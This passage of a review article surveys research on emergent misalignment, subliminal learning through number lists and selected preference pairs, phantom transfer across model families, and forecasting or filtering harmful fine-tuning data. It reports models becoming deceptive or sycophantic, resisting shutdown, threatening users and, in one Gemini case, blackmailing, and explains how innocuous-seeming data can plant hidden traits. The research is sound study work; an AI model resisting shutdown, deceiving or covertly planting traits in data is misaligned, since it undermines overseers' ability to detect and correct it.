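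A persona can also vary between conversations. A model might learn that the assistant is malicious when it gives advice and trustworthy when it writes code, which would fit the results on format. But such a flexible explanation is hard to refute. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, tends to deny a correct sum and then confirm it, which a normal person would not do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a character about whom it had learned contradictory things, though they are unsure how complete their explanation is.

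The explanations conflict less than this debate suggests. Personas could explain which behaviours change together, while similarity could explain which prompts bring out the changes. Both ideas are compatible with the finding that a general change takes smaller weights than a narrow one. Researchers still disagree about whether the changes come from a few shared features, as Wang and colleagues' results suggest, or differ with each dataset.

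### Answer length and apparent recovery

If training had merely selected the wrong persona, a few good examples might be enough to select the right one again. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment rate to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5% but did not fully undo the narrow habit of writing insecure code. That model still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

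*An Emergent Mirage* traced most of a similar recovery to answer length. It also describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. The model recovered after about 40 safe examples. In one version, it then stayed well behaved during the second round of risky advice, as if the safe examples had made it immune.

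The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the immunity disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. They saw similar trends with medical advice. The paper does not establish how length had this effect. The model may have learned to connect good advice with long answers and bad advice with short ones, so that the short risky answers no longer affected its longer replies to open questions.

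The risky advice still caused emergent misalignment when lengths were matched, so the effect is not just an artefact of length. But the finding casts doubt on claims about how long the effect lasts. Length is less likely to explain the recovery with secure code, because secure and insecure solutions to similar tasks are probably about the same length. The health advice differed from the insecure code in far more than length. *An Emergent Mirage* covers only one model, and repeating its length-matched test on others would show how general the problem is.

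### Eight behaviours instead of one rate

Most of these experiments report a single misalignment rate, often from the same eight questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) instead measure eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content. Their test, EMERGE, has 3,202 items and leaves out those from the area of the fine-tuning data, so a model trained on insecure code gets no questions about malware. It also measures whether the model has become less capable, because a model that has only become worse at answering can look dishonest.

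For each behaviour, the test compares the rate $r$ before fine-tuning with the rate $r'$ afterwards:

$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

$\Delta$ is the share of the possible increase that occurred. If deception rises from 50% to 70%, $\Delta$ is 0.4, while a rise from 10% to 30% gives 0.22.

The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each. The table shows the average shifts for six of the models:

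| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no shift, which suggests that the flawed answers cause the effect. Some of Ministral's large shift may be due to lost ability, because its scores on ordinary capability tests fell by almost seven percentage points. Larger models were not clearly more or less susceptible than smaller ones, although Betley, Warncke and colleagues had found stronger effects in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than in weaker OpenAI models.

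Across the 104 fine-tuned models, the misalignment rate on the usual eight questions had a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift in behaviour, so the questions measured the overall size of the change fairly well. But they often did not show which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Models trained on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the eight questions, yet their shift in discrimination was 0.18. A developer who relied on these questions would have concluded that the dataset was harmless to these models.

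These differences count against the simplest version of the persona explanation, in which a single villainous persona takes over and every kind of bad behaviour increases together. They are consistent with a mixture of personas or an effect that depends on the dataset. However, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, and other experiments have shown that whether emergent misalignment appears at all can depend on the random seed.

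Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, but this result is also hard to interpret. The researchers fine-tuned the model by adding small sets of weights to parts of the network, a common method in this research. Only 16 of its 64 layers use standard attention to combine information from different tokens. The other 48 use a different mechanism, which the added weights did not modify. The model may resist emergent misalignment, or this method of fine-tuning may have had too little influence on it.

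## How can data pass on a trait that it does not show?

In subliminal learning, the training data never mention the trait they pass on, so even a careful reader who could have objected to the insecure code or the outdated bird names would find nothing to object to. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published their work in *Nature* in April 2026.

### Number lists from a teacher that loves owls

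The experiment uses two copies of one language model. One copy, the teacher, gets a system prompt such as "You love owls", and the researchers ask it to continue short lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, it might add 654, 823, 571, 298. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune the student, a fresh copy without the system prompt, on the remaining lists. Afterwards, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

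*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a teacher that favoured cats. The researchers trained students on 25,800 lists and asked each one for its favourite animal in 50 different ways. With the training method that passed on the preference most strongly, the student named the cat 87% of the time. With another common method, it did so 3% of the time, not much more than the untrained model's rate of about 1%, reported in an earlier post on the same work, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*. Many students replied "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned their teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions, so the direct question alone can miss the effect.

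Teachers have also passed on traits through computer code and written-out reasoning. According to Nature Asia's Japanese notice of the *Nature* paper, students trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

Several checks suggest that the lists contain no readable message. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to find the trait in the data, without success. A model given hundreds or thousands of the examples in its prompt could not identify the animal either, although training on them changes its preference. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the signal, so the signal must depend on their order, not just on which numbers are common.

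Nature Asia reports that the trait passes mainly from a teacher to a student that starts from the same model. For example, a GPT-4.1 teacher can influence a GPT-4.1 student.

### Why one small step cannot lead away from the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this condition. A model with only two weights illustrates the idea. Suppose that the quickest way to raise the model's score for "owl" is to move its weights in the direction $a=(1,2)$, and that for the number 087 the quickest direction is $b=(2,1)$. Training raises a teacher's score for "owl" by moving its weights by $0.1a$. Because both scores use the same weights, its score for 087 also rises, by $0.1\,(a\cdot b)=0.4$.

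A student with the original weights now learns to copy the teacher's score for 087. With a step size of 0.1, its weights move by $0.1\times0.4\times b=(0.08,\,0.04)$. This raises its score for "owl" by 0.16, although its training involved only a number. For a teacher step of size $\varepsilon$ and a student step of size $\eta$, the student's owl score changes by

$$\eta\,\varepsilon\,(a\cdot b)^2,$$

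which cannot be negative. The link between owls and 087 enters twice, when the teacher's preference changes its numbers and when the student's numbers change its preference. If liking owls made the teacher avoid 087, the student would learn to avoid 087 too, and this would again make it like owls more.

The general proof has the same form. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each output on the training prompts changes with each weight. If the teacher moves from the shared starting weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$, its outputs change by about $J\Delta_T$. A student that takes one gradient step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs moves by $\Delta_S=\eta J^\top J\Delta_T$, so

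$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

If the teacher was updated to lower some loss, such as a penalty for not choosing owls, the student's update also lowers that loss, unless the teacher's update did not change its outputs on the training prompts. In that case, the loss stays the same.

The theorem assumes that the student copies the teacher's full outputs, starts from the same weights and takes a single small step, and it does not guarantee a large effect. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that as a teacher moves further from the starting model, it at first becomes easier to imitate because the difference is clearer. Beyond some distance, though, practical training may recover a smaller fraction of the change. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) trained small student networks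 to copy a digit classifier's extra outputs, which had no assigned meaning, and found that the students kept moving in the teacher's direction over many steps.

The term $\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2$ also suggests that varied training prompts should pass on a trait better, since they reveal more of the teacher's change. Consistent with this, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that random numbers and gibberish passed on a bias better than medical text did. In another test, students copied only a random selection of the numbers in the teacher's internal state. Students that copied 500 or more showed the bias at close to the teacher's rate, and the effect largely disappeared only when they copied a single number.

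The two-weight model also shows why the trait fails to pass to a student with different starting weights. If that student's directions for "owl" and 087 are $a'$ and $b'$, its owl score changes by $\eta\varepsilon(a\cdot b)(a'\cdot b')$. With $a'=(1,-3)$ and $b'=(2,1)$, the change is −0.04, so the student likes owls slightly less. Over thousands of numbers, these accidental links raise the score in some cases and lower it in others, so they mostly cancel. In a student with the teacher's starting weights, every term is a square, so the terms add up instead of cancelling.

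### Hidden effects in ordinary preference data

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that a trait can also hide in data that no biased teacher has written. They started from an existing preference dataset, in which every prompt $p$ has a preferred answer $r^+$ and a rejected answer $r^-$. They described the trait by an instruction $s$, such as "You really love owls", and gave each pair the score

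$$\big[\log P(r^+|s,p)-\log P(r^-|s,p)\big]-\big[\log P(r^+|p)-\log P(r^-|p)\big].$$

The probabilities come from a language model that reads the answers but does not write any. Suppose the prompt asks for advice on household budgeting, and the model gives these values:

| | $\log P(r^+)$ | $\log P(r^-)$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the owl instruction | −40.0 | −42.0 | 2.0 |
| Without it | −40.5 | −42.3 | 1.8 |

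The score is 0.2. Taking the difference between the two answers removes any effect that the instruction has on both of them, such as making long replies less likely. Subtracting the 1.8 removes the preference that the model has without the instruction. The remaining 0.2 is the instruction's own effect on the choice. The instruction multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$, and it can do this even if neither answer mentions an owl.

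The researchers removed the pairs that related directly to the trait, kept the highest-scoring pairs from the rest, and trained a student on them without the instruction. Depending on the instruction, students developed a favourite animal, answered in Spanish after training on English text, or took on the persona of an evil ruler.

To explain this, Aden-Ali and colleagues approximate a model's log-probabilities by a product of two vectors:

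$$\log P(r|s,p)\approx\phi(s)\cdot\psi(p,r).$$

One vector depends only on the instruction, and the other only on the prompt and answer. Vectors of about 10,000 numbers capture much of the behaviour of real models. Adding the instruction shifts the instruction vector by $v=\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ means no instruction. The score measures how far a pair of answers points in the direction of $v$.

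Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain that the argument assumes fine-tuning hardly changes the vectors $\psi$ and mainly shifts $\phi(\varnothing)$ in the direction of the summed training examples. If that sum points towards $v$, the trained model behaves as if it had received the instruction. This is a working hypothesis with less direct support than the approximation itself.

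The number lists fit the same account, because a teacher's own samples lean towards its trait. Let $P_b$ be the teacher's probabilities with the preference, and let $P_1,\dots,P_K$ be its probabilities under $K$ neutral prompts. The lean of a reply is the logarithm of its probability under $P_b$ minus the average of its logarithms under the neutral prompts. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proves that the average lean for a prompt is

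$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_b\,\|\,P_k)\ge 0,$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero only if they are identical. The teacher's samples therefore lean towards the preference as soon as the preference changes its numbers at all.

### How weak pushes add up

Suppose that each example pushes the model towards the trait by 0.01 and also carries independent noise of size 1. In a single example, the noise is 100 times larger than the push. As with the surplus of "also" in the football lover's recipes, the noise grows only as the square root of the number of examples:

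| Examples | Total push | Typical noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

Selecting examples can create such a push even when the full dataset has none overall. Suppose the pushes in an ordinary dataset follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. The 5% of examples with the strongest push then average about 0.02. If we train on 25,000 of them, the total push is about 516 and the noise about 158. If we trained on 25,000 examples drawn at random instead, the total push would typically be less than 2.

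The noise shrinks relative to the push only if the examples are independent. Forty passes over the same 10,000 examples multiply both the push and the noise by 40, so their ratio stays at 1. Similarly, Feng and colleagues found that after 40 passes over 10,000 number lists, students with many adjustable weights still had a weaker preference for cats than students trained twice on 25,800 different lists. However, the preference of the students trained on repeated lists kept rising slowly, which the simple sum does not predict.

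The total also grows before it shows in the model's answers. In one run described in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, the student's probability of naming the cat rose smoothly from the start, but its sampled answers did not mention cats for the first thousand steps. A common sampling method excludes improbable words, so the cat appeared only once its probability had passed a threshold.

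Real training is less efficient than the sum suggests. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats learning the trait as a noisy inverse problem, in which the student must infer the teacher's change from the teacher's outputs. Such problems magnify errors. If part of the change alters the outputs by only a hundredth of that part's size, an error of 0.01 in the outputs becomes an error of 1 in the student's estimate of that part. A tiny error in each gradient can therefore dominate the final result.

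### What does the student learn?

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student mostly learns one direction in its activations. To get a steering vector for the trait, they took the teacher's average activations with the trait prompt and subtracted its average activations with a neutral prompt. During fine-tuning, the change in the student's activations aligned increasingly with this vector. A student trained on lists from a neutral teacher showed almost no such alignment.

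They also removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, which eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student. Steering an ordinary model with the vector, without any trait prompt, produced lists that passed on the preference. In the trained student, undoing the shift along its learned direction removed over half of the trait.

This account can predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the students' preferences correlated at 0.75 with how well the teacher's vector steered an untrained model. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not steer the model, and none of those preferences passed to a student. Peacocks were an exception, since their vector steered well but the preference appeared only after longer training. When teachers were steered with random vectors, which correspond to no recognisable trait, students learned those vectors too.

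Hadley and Gultepe agree only in part. In Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they gave teachers a preference either through a prompt or by adding a steering vector to one layer. Students of steered teachers learned that vector at the same layer. Students of prompted teachers did not, although they acquired the preference about as well or better. Training only a steering vector on the steered teachers' lists passed on the preference better than ordinary fine-tuning did, but training one on the prompted teachers' lists failed to pass it on.

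Part of this disagreement may come from how each group defined the vector. Hadley and Gultepe compared activations on "Tell me about cats" with the average over 55 animals, so a student could have learned Blank and colleagues' vector without resembling Hadley and Gultepe's. That would not explain why Hadley and Gultepe failed when they trained a vector directly, though they tried only one layer in each model. I think Blank and colleagues' interventions are good evidence that a single direction produces much of the effect in the models they tested, but they acknowledge that it does not account for all of it.

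The two groups agree more about why the lists carry a signal. A teacher that favors cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Other models could share a meaningful link like this, but the link might instead be an accident of the teacher's weights. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should blur meaningful links, but it made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. The theorem predicts this if the noise creates new accidental links, since each link contributes a square. The test used only one form of noise, and the result does not establish that accidental links cause the whole effect in unaltered models.

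Earlier explanations focused on particular tokens. Zur and colleagues suggested that certain animals and numbers are coupled in a model's output layer, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". But Schrodi and colleagues found that the preference was still passed on when they left such numbers out of training. They traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would continue a list differently. New lists may help more than repeated ones because each new divergence token rules out some of the other animals that could have explained the data.

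### Training settings can hide or reveal the trait

The training method made the difference between 3% and 87% in Feng and colleagues' experiment. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A low-rank adapter restricts the change to each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices,

$$\Delta W=BA,$$

whose shared inner dimension is the rank. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, and a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,000. The student with a rank-1 adapter was the one that named the cat 87% of the time, and the fully fine-tuned student managed 3%.

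Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect exists only because of such adapters, usually abbreviated as LoRA. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at middle ranks. Feng and colleagues attribute that peak to using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. With 500,000 lists, every rank they tested passed on the preference strongly, and so did full fine-tuning.

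Blank and colleagues also concluded that subliminal learning in language models needs an adaptive optimiser. But Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found that subliminal learning needs neither such an optimiser nor low-rank training if the teacher is steered. Feng and colleagues reached the same conclusion for prompted teachers. Plain gradient descent transferred the preference with 100,000 different lists, but not with 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of steps.

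Penalties that keep the weight changes small also strengthened the effect, even though engineers use them to stop models from learning too much from their data. By contrast, weight decay reduced the influence of rare marks in the image experiments by Yang and colleagues described earlier. The difference may be that a mark helps on only a few pictures, so learning it adds a large penalty relative to the improvement, whereas a preference for cats makes every list from a cat-loving teacher slightly more probable. When large changes are penalised, the model does better to make one small change that helps on every list than to memorise thousands of lists.

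Feng and colleagues propose a similar explanation based on simplicity, but they have tested it mostly on simple preferences. For each method, they reported results at the learning rate that produced the strongest trait, so their percentages show what the method can do, not what a typical training run would do. Even so, a company could find that a dataset has no effect with full fine-tuning, and then see the trait appear when a customer trains an adapter on the same data.

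### Why some traits cross between model families

In phantom transfer, a teacher model passes on a preference, such as a fondness for Catholicism, through its answers to ordinary questions. This works even when the teacher and student come from different companies, which seems to contradict the claim that they need to share a starting model. The researchers filter out every answer that refers to the target of the preference, using fixed rules and another model told what to look for.

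Ordinary prose can contain hints that such filters miss. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes this kind of transfer to Qwen, OLMo and Gemma students, but acknowledges that the effect is not strictly subliminal, because the text keeps associations with the target. The students sometimes acquired a related preference instead, such as admiration for Lenin after training on answers from a teacher that admired Stalin. This is easy to explain if the data convey a topic, but not if they convey an accidental code for one name.

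Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, made these hints visible. They used a program that turns a text into a vector representing its meaning, and subtracted the vector for an unbiased model's answer to the same question. They averaged the differences over the dataset and looked for the closest words in a large vocabulary. A simpler version of the method, which averages vectors for single words, gave results such as these:

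| Teacher | Preference for the UK | Preference for Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | telly, bloke, Mum | compassion, dignity, morals |
| Gemma 12B | antiques, vintage, pub | contemplation, spirituality |
| Qwen3 14B | enjoy, celebrate, welcome | respect, should, must |

With the better version, a word related to the target appeared among the 20 closest words for 97% of the biased datasets, and unrelated targets produced a false match 7% of the time. These rates correspond to a correlation of 0.83 between the matches and the true targets, where 0 would mean guessing. This version needed an unbiased copy of the teacher for comparison. When Jürß and Liò used other models instead, the correlation fell to 0.46, because each model has its own style, which hides part of the signal. The remaining errors in the easier test were also between targets with related meanings, with Reagan mistaken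 for Stalin and New York for the United Kingdom.

The two-weight model accounts for both results. A student from another family changes by $\eta\varepsilon(a\cdot b)(a'\cdot b')$, which is positive whenever the trait and the output have the same kind of link in both models. Models from different companies learn from much the same human writing, so they all connect "telly" with Britain, and these terms add up, but they have no common reason to connect owls with 087. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo with its own vector for a trait, it became worse at predicting the number lists that Qwen had written with the same trait. For two OLMo models from one family, each model's vector did work on the other's lists.

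Log-linear selection relies on meaning that models share, since it works with ordinary prose answers. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that the vectors $\psi(p,r)$ are roughly the same in different models, and therefore predict that a selected dataset will affect other model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms this for sycophancy and misalignment. Selected pairs passed on these traits to several different students, while random pairs from the same collection had a weaker effect. The assumption seems to hold much less well for number lists, where the links between the numbers and the trait differ from model to model.

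Schrodi and colleagues, and later Feng and colleagues, found weak transfer of preferences through number lists between different base models. Brockers and colleagues showed that in a small digit classifier, the teacher and student need only compatible output layers, not identical starting weights. Using a different base model for the student than for the teacher therefore removes most of the risk from meaningless data such as number lists, but little of the risk from prose.

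## Can the effect be foreseen by reading the data?

Nobody could find a love of owls by reading lists of numbers, but most fine-tuning data consist of ordinary questions and answers, where a careful person or a language model might notice signs of the effect. To measure how often such readers are right, researchers need many datasets with known side effects. Until recently they had only a few dozen, such as the insecure code and the outdated bird names, which they had either built by hand or come across by accident.

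### A collection of 6,575 datasets

Ye and colleagues automated the search. They looked for datasets that meet three conditions:

- Training on the data makes a model show a certain behaviour more often than before.
- The data look like ordinary post-training data.
- Someone reading the data would not expect the behaviour.

Meeting all three at once is hard because the easiest way to produce a behaviour is to put examples of it in the data, where a reader would see them.

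The researchers chose eight behaviours: encouraging self-harm, treating drunk driving as normal, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, speaking as if from the 19th century, becoming distressed when criticised, favouring academic careers, and siding with a superior civilisation against humanity. They wrote 75 to 96 test questions for each. A fine-tuned model answered every question once, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 1. They counted a dataset as causing a behaviour if the average score was above the original model's 95% confidence interval and at least three answers showed the behaviour.

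A judge model measured how natural each dataset looked by repeatedly comparing it with others and picking the one that looked more like real post-training data. To measure surprise, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 each read the whole dataset and picked one of the eight behaviours. A dataset was rated more surprising when more of them picked wrongly.

The search used a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and produced 9,119 candidates. Of these, 6,575 passed the final checks, which included rescoring by a stronger judge that was not used in the search. All three versions of GPT-5.6 missed the intended behaviour in 20% of the collection. Claude Opus 4.8, which could instead describe up to four likely side effects in its own words, gave a full match for 19% of the datasets and no match for another 19%.

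One dataset contains short, sensible household tips about yellowing houseplants, stripped screws and puppies that chew the furniture. After training on it, the model gave the current date as around 1892 in one answer and the 1950s in another. Only six of its 81 answers showed any sign of this behaviour, compared with none of the original model's. The brief, direct tips may simply have trained the model to name a year instead of explaining that it has no access to the date. Many effects in the collection are similarly weak.

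### What researchers could predict

Ye and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read 64 of the datasets, eight for each behaviour. Each person read nine datasets, including one that openly displayed a behaviour as an attention check. Ye and colleagues excluded the four people who got that one wrong. The other 21, most of them PhD students, made 168 predictions. For each prediction, they saw ten examples from a dataset, could open all 150, and chose one of the eight behaviours. Their median time was 2.6 minutes.

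After the study, the researchers discovered that many datasets cause several of the behaviours. They therefore fine-tuned two more models on each of the 64 datasets and added a more generous way of counting, in which an answer is also right if it names another behaviour that appeared in both models. The table compares the two counts:

| Method | Any behaviour that the dataset causes | Only the intended behaviour |
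|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 50% | 12.5% |
| Always answering "resisting shutdown" | about 67% | 12.5% |
| The 21 researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The researchers beat chance by only 13 percentage points on the generous count and 8 on the strict one. The 95% confidence intervals are about 14 points wide, so the real advantage could be very small. Someone who answered "resisting shutdown" every time would have done better than the researchers on the generous count, because 43 of the 64 datasets cause that behaviour. Ye and colleagues think the behaviour is so common because fine-tuning makes the model discuss being shut down, whereas the original model often gives a disclaimer or a stock refusal.

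GPT-5.6 Sol also benefited from this. It answered three times for each dataset, 192 times in all, and named the intended behaviour in 110 answers. In 64 of the other 82, it answered "resisting shutdown", and 44 of those were right on the generous count, along with only 12 other answers. Always answering "resisting shutdown" would give about the same success rate as 44 in 64, so those 44 answers are no evidence that the model had found anything in the particular datasets.

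The strict count is therefore a better measure of what the model learned by reading, and the model's lead over the researchers was even larger on that count. Ye and colleagues had picked equal numbers of datasets that none, one, two or all three versions of GPT-5.6 had identified, which fixed the average strict accuracy of those earlier attempts at 50%. Because of this selection, the model's 57% does not estimate its accuracy on the whole collection. Its lead is still informative, because the researchers read the same 64 datasets.

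The researchers were right more often when they felt more confident. They scored 22 points above chance on the least natural third of the datasets but only 7 points above chance on the most natural third, which looks most like the data developers use.

### Do the side effects belong to the data?

Reading the data can reveal an effect only if the effect depends mainly on the data. To test whether this was so, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models (two Llama models and three larger Qwen models) on every dataset. For 72% of the datasets, the behaviour rose above its normal rate in all five models. This share was 84% for datasets whose effect all three versions of GPT-5.6 had identified, but 53% for those whose effect none had identified. Effects that are harder to foresee are thus more likely to depend on the model, so someone who reads only the data lacks part of the explanation.

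These figures may exaggerate how much the content of a dataset matters. The researchers later found that fine-tuning on ordinary data is enough to push some of the behaviours above the original threshold. A follow-up collection, with 6,915 datasets and 18 behaviours, uses a stricter rule. The researchers fine-tuned 40 models on random samples of Tülu 3's data, and a dataset now qualifies only if its score $E$ also satisfies

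$$E > \mu + 3\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of those 40 models.

Even under this rule, some effects did not replicate. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning for 540 of the datasets, 66% passed again. The old and new scores had a correlation of 0.96, so strong effects stayed strong, and the failures were mostly weak effects. We should expect this when a search tries a huge number of datasets and keeps those that pass a threshold once. A dataset whose typical score is exactly at the threshold passes about half the time, so some of the datasets in the collection passed by luck.

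Among the datasets whose intended effect returned, 96% also caused at least one of the other 17 behaviours, and they caused four on average, so a wrong prediction could still match a real side effect. GPT-5.6 made 1,030 wrong choices on these 540 datasets, and 28% of them matched a real side effect, compared with 17% of random wrong choices. But nearly all of this advantage came from two very common behaviours, resisting shutdown and endorsing a user's delusions. When those two did not count as matches, 9% of the model's wrong choices matched a real side effect, no more than for random ones.

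All of these datasets are synthetic, and the tests consist of single questions. A method that predicts these datasets' effects well could still fail on the much larger data mixtures that companies use.

### Forecasting whether anything will go wrong

The readers in this study knew that every dataset had a side effect and only had to identify it. A developer usually has the harder task of predicting whether a dataset will cause any problem at all. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this.

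The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. Ten of the datasets contained subtly bad answers that the researchers had written with the help of language models, and six contained correct answers about subjects such as astronomy. The other 16 came from two real post-training collections, and most of these had bad examples mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%. The researchers measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. They counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose the misaligned answers significantly more often after fine-tuning, and if the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning usually causes.

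The final test held out the five most capable models and some of the datasets, so a forecaster had to predict how new data would affect stronger models than it had seen. A failure emerged in about 22% of the 426 test cases.

When Chen and colleagues simply showed language models 100 training examples and asked for the probability that the failure would emerge, most models did badly. Each model's score was the chance that it ranked a random case where the failure emerged above one where it did not, the same measure as for the pneumonia detectors. The 17 models scored from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The original versions of the fine-tuned models scored 0.45 when forecasting their own changes, which is no better than guessing.

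A more elaborate forecaster did better. A language model first inspects the dataset with search tools and writes a report on any bad patterns. The forecast then uses four numbers:

- $\alpha$: how often this failure emerged in earlier experiments with other models and datasets
- $\gamma$: how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure, according to a model that reads the report
- $B$: the highest such score for any of the 16 failures, a sign of how bad the dataset is in general
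- $b$: how often the target model already chooses the misaligned answer before fine-tuning

Logistic regression, the method from the earlier example with two cues, combines them into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1\alpha+w_2\gamma+w_3B+w_4b)}}.$$

Chen and colleagues also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Lower is better, and forecasts that are too confident do badly. For comparison, the first row of the table gives the result of always forecasting 22%:

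| Forecaster | Ranking score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 22% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Inkling, an open model, without special training | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Inkling after training on earlier outcomes | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four numbers | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Logistic regression on the four numbers | 0.80 | 0.13 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the regression once it had the four numbers. But its probabilities were so badly calibrated that always predicting 22% would have given a better Brier score. Language models seem more useful here for reading the data than for turning what they find into a probability.

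The regression relies mostly on $B$, which had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures a dataset caused. It therefore mainly detects whether a dataset is bad in general. As with the shutdown answers, knowing how common each failure is can improve a forecast without giving any information about the particular dataset. This works best for familiar failures, because there are no earlier outcomes for a behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

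On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, the regression was right 69.7% of the time. Suppose that it catches 70% of the cases where a failure will emerge and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. The value of a warning then depends on how common failures are:

| Cases in which a failure emerges | Correct warnings per 1,000 cases | False warnings per 1,000 cases | Share of warnings that are correct |
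|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 154 | 234 | 40% |
| 5% | 35 | 285 | 11% |
| 1% | 7 | 297 | 2% |

The first row has the same failure rate as the benchmark, which was built to include many bad datasets. If failures are much rarer in a company's ordinary data, most warnings will be false. The warnings could still help the company decide which datasets to test first, since training a small model on a suspicious dataset costs much less than retraining a commercial one.

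The benchmark covers only fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time. It also measures which answer a model selects from a list, and this can differ from what the model does in conversation.

### Removing the suspicious examples

A developer who suspects that a dataset contains harmful examples can try to delete them and keep the rest. Chen and colleagues used a language model to find bad examples in a labelled mixture, and it was more accurate when it was also given the forecaster's findings. They then applied this method to 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a real post-training dataset. All 1,000 had already passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data.

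On the multiple-choice questions, filtering this way added the least misalignment in three of the four models tested and tied with an ordinary filter in the fourth. Deleting half the conversations at random was the worst option for three of the four models, but results were mixed when random deletion removed only as many examples as the filter had. In an automated audit of GPT-4.1's conversations, measured misalignment rose by 0.09 with the filter and by 0.13 without filtering. That difference is within the margin of error, so the evidence that filtering improved behaviour outside the multiple-choice test is weak.

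Filtering can also fail when the examples that show a trait are not the only ones that pass it on. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through fine-tuning but no later post-training. Its unwanted traits included confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a highly contrived test. They traced both largely to the teacher model that had written the example answers. For certain small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the traits, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not.

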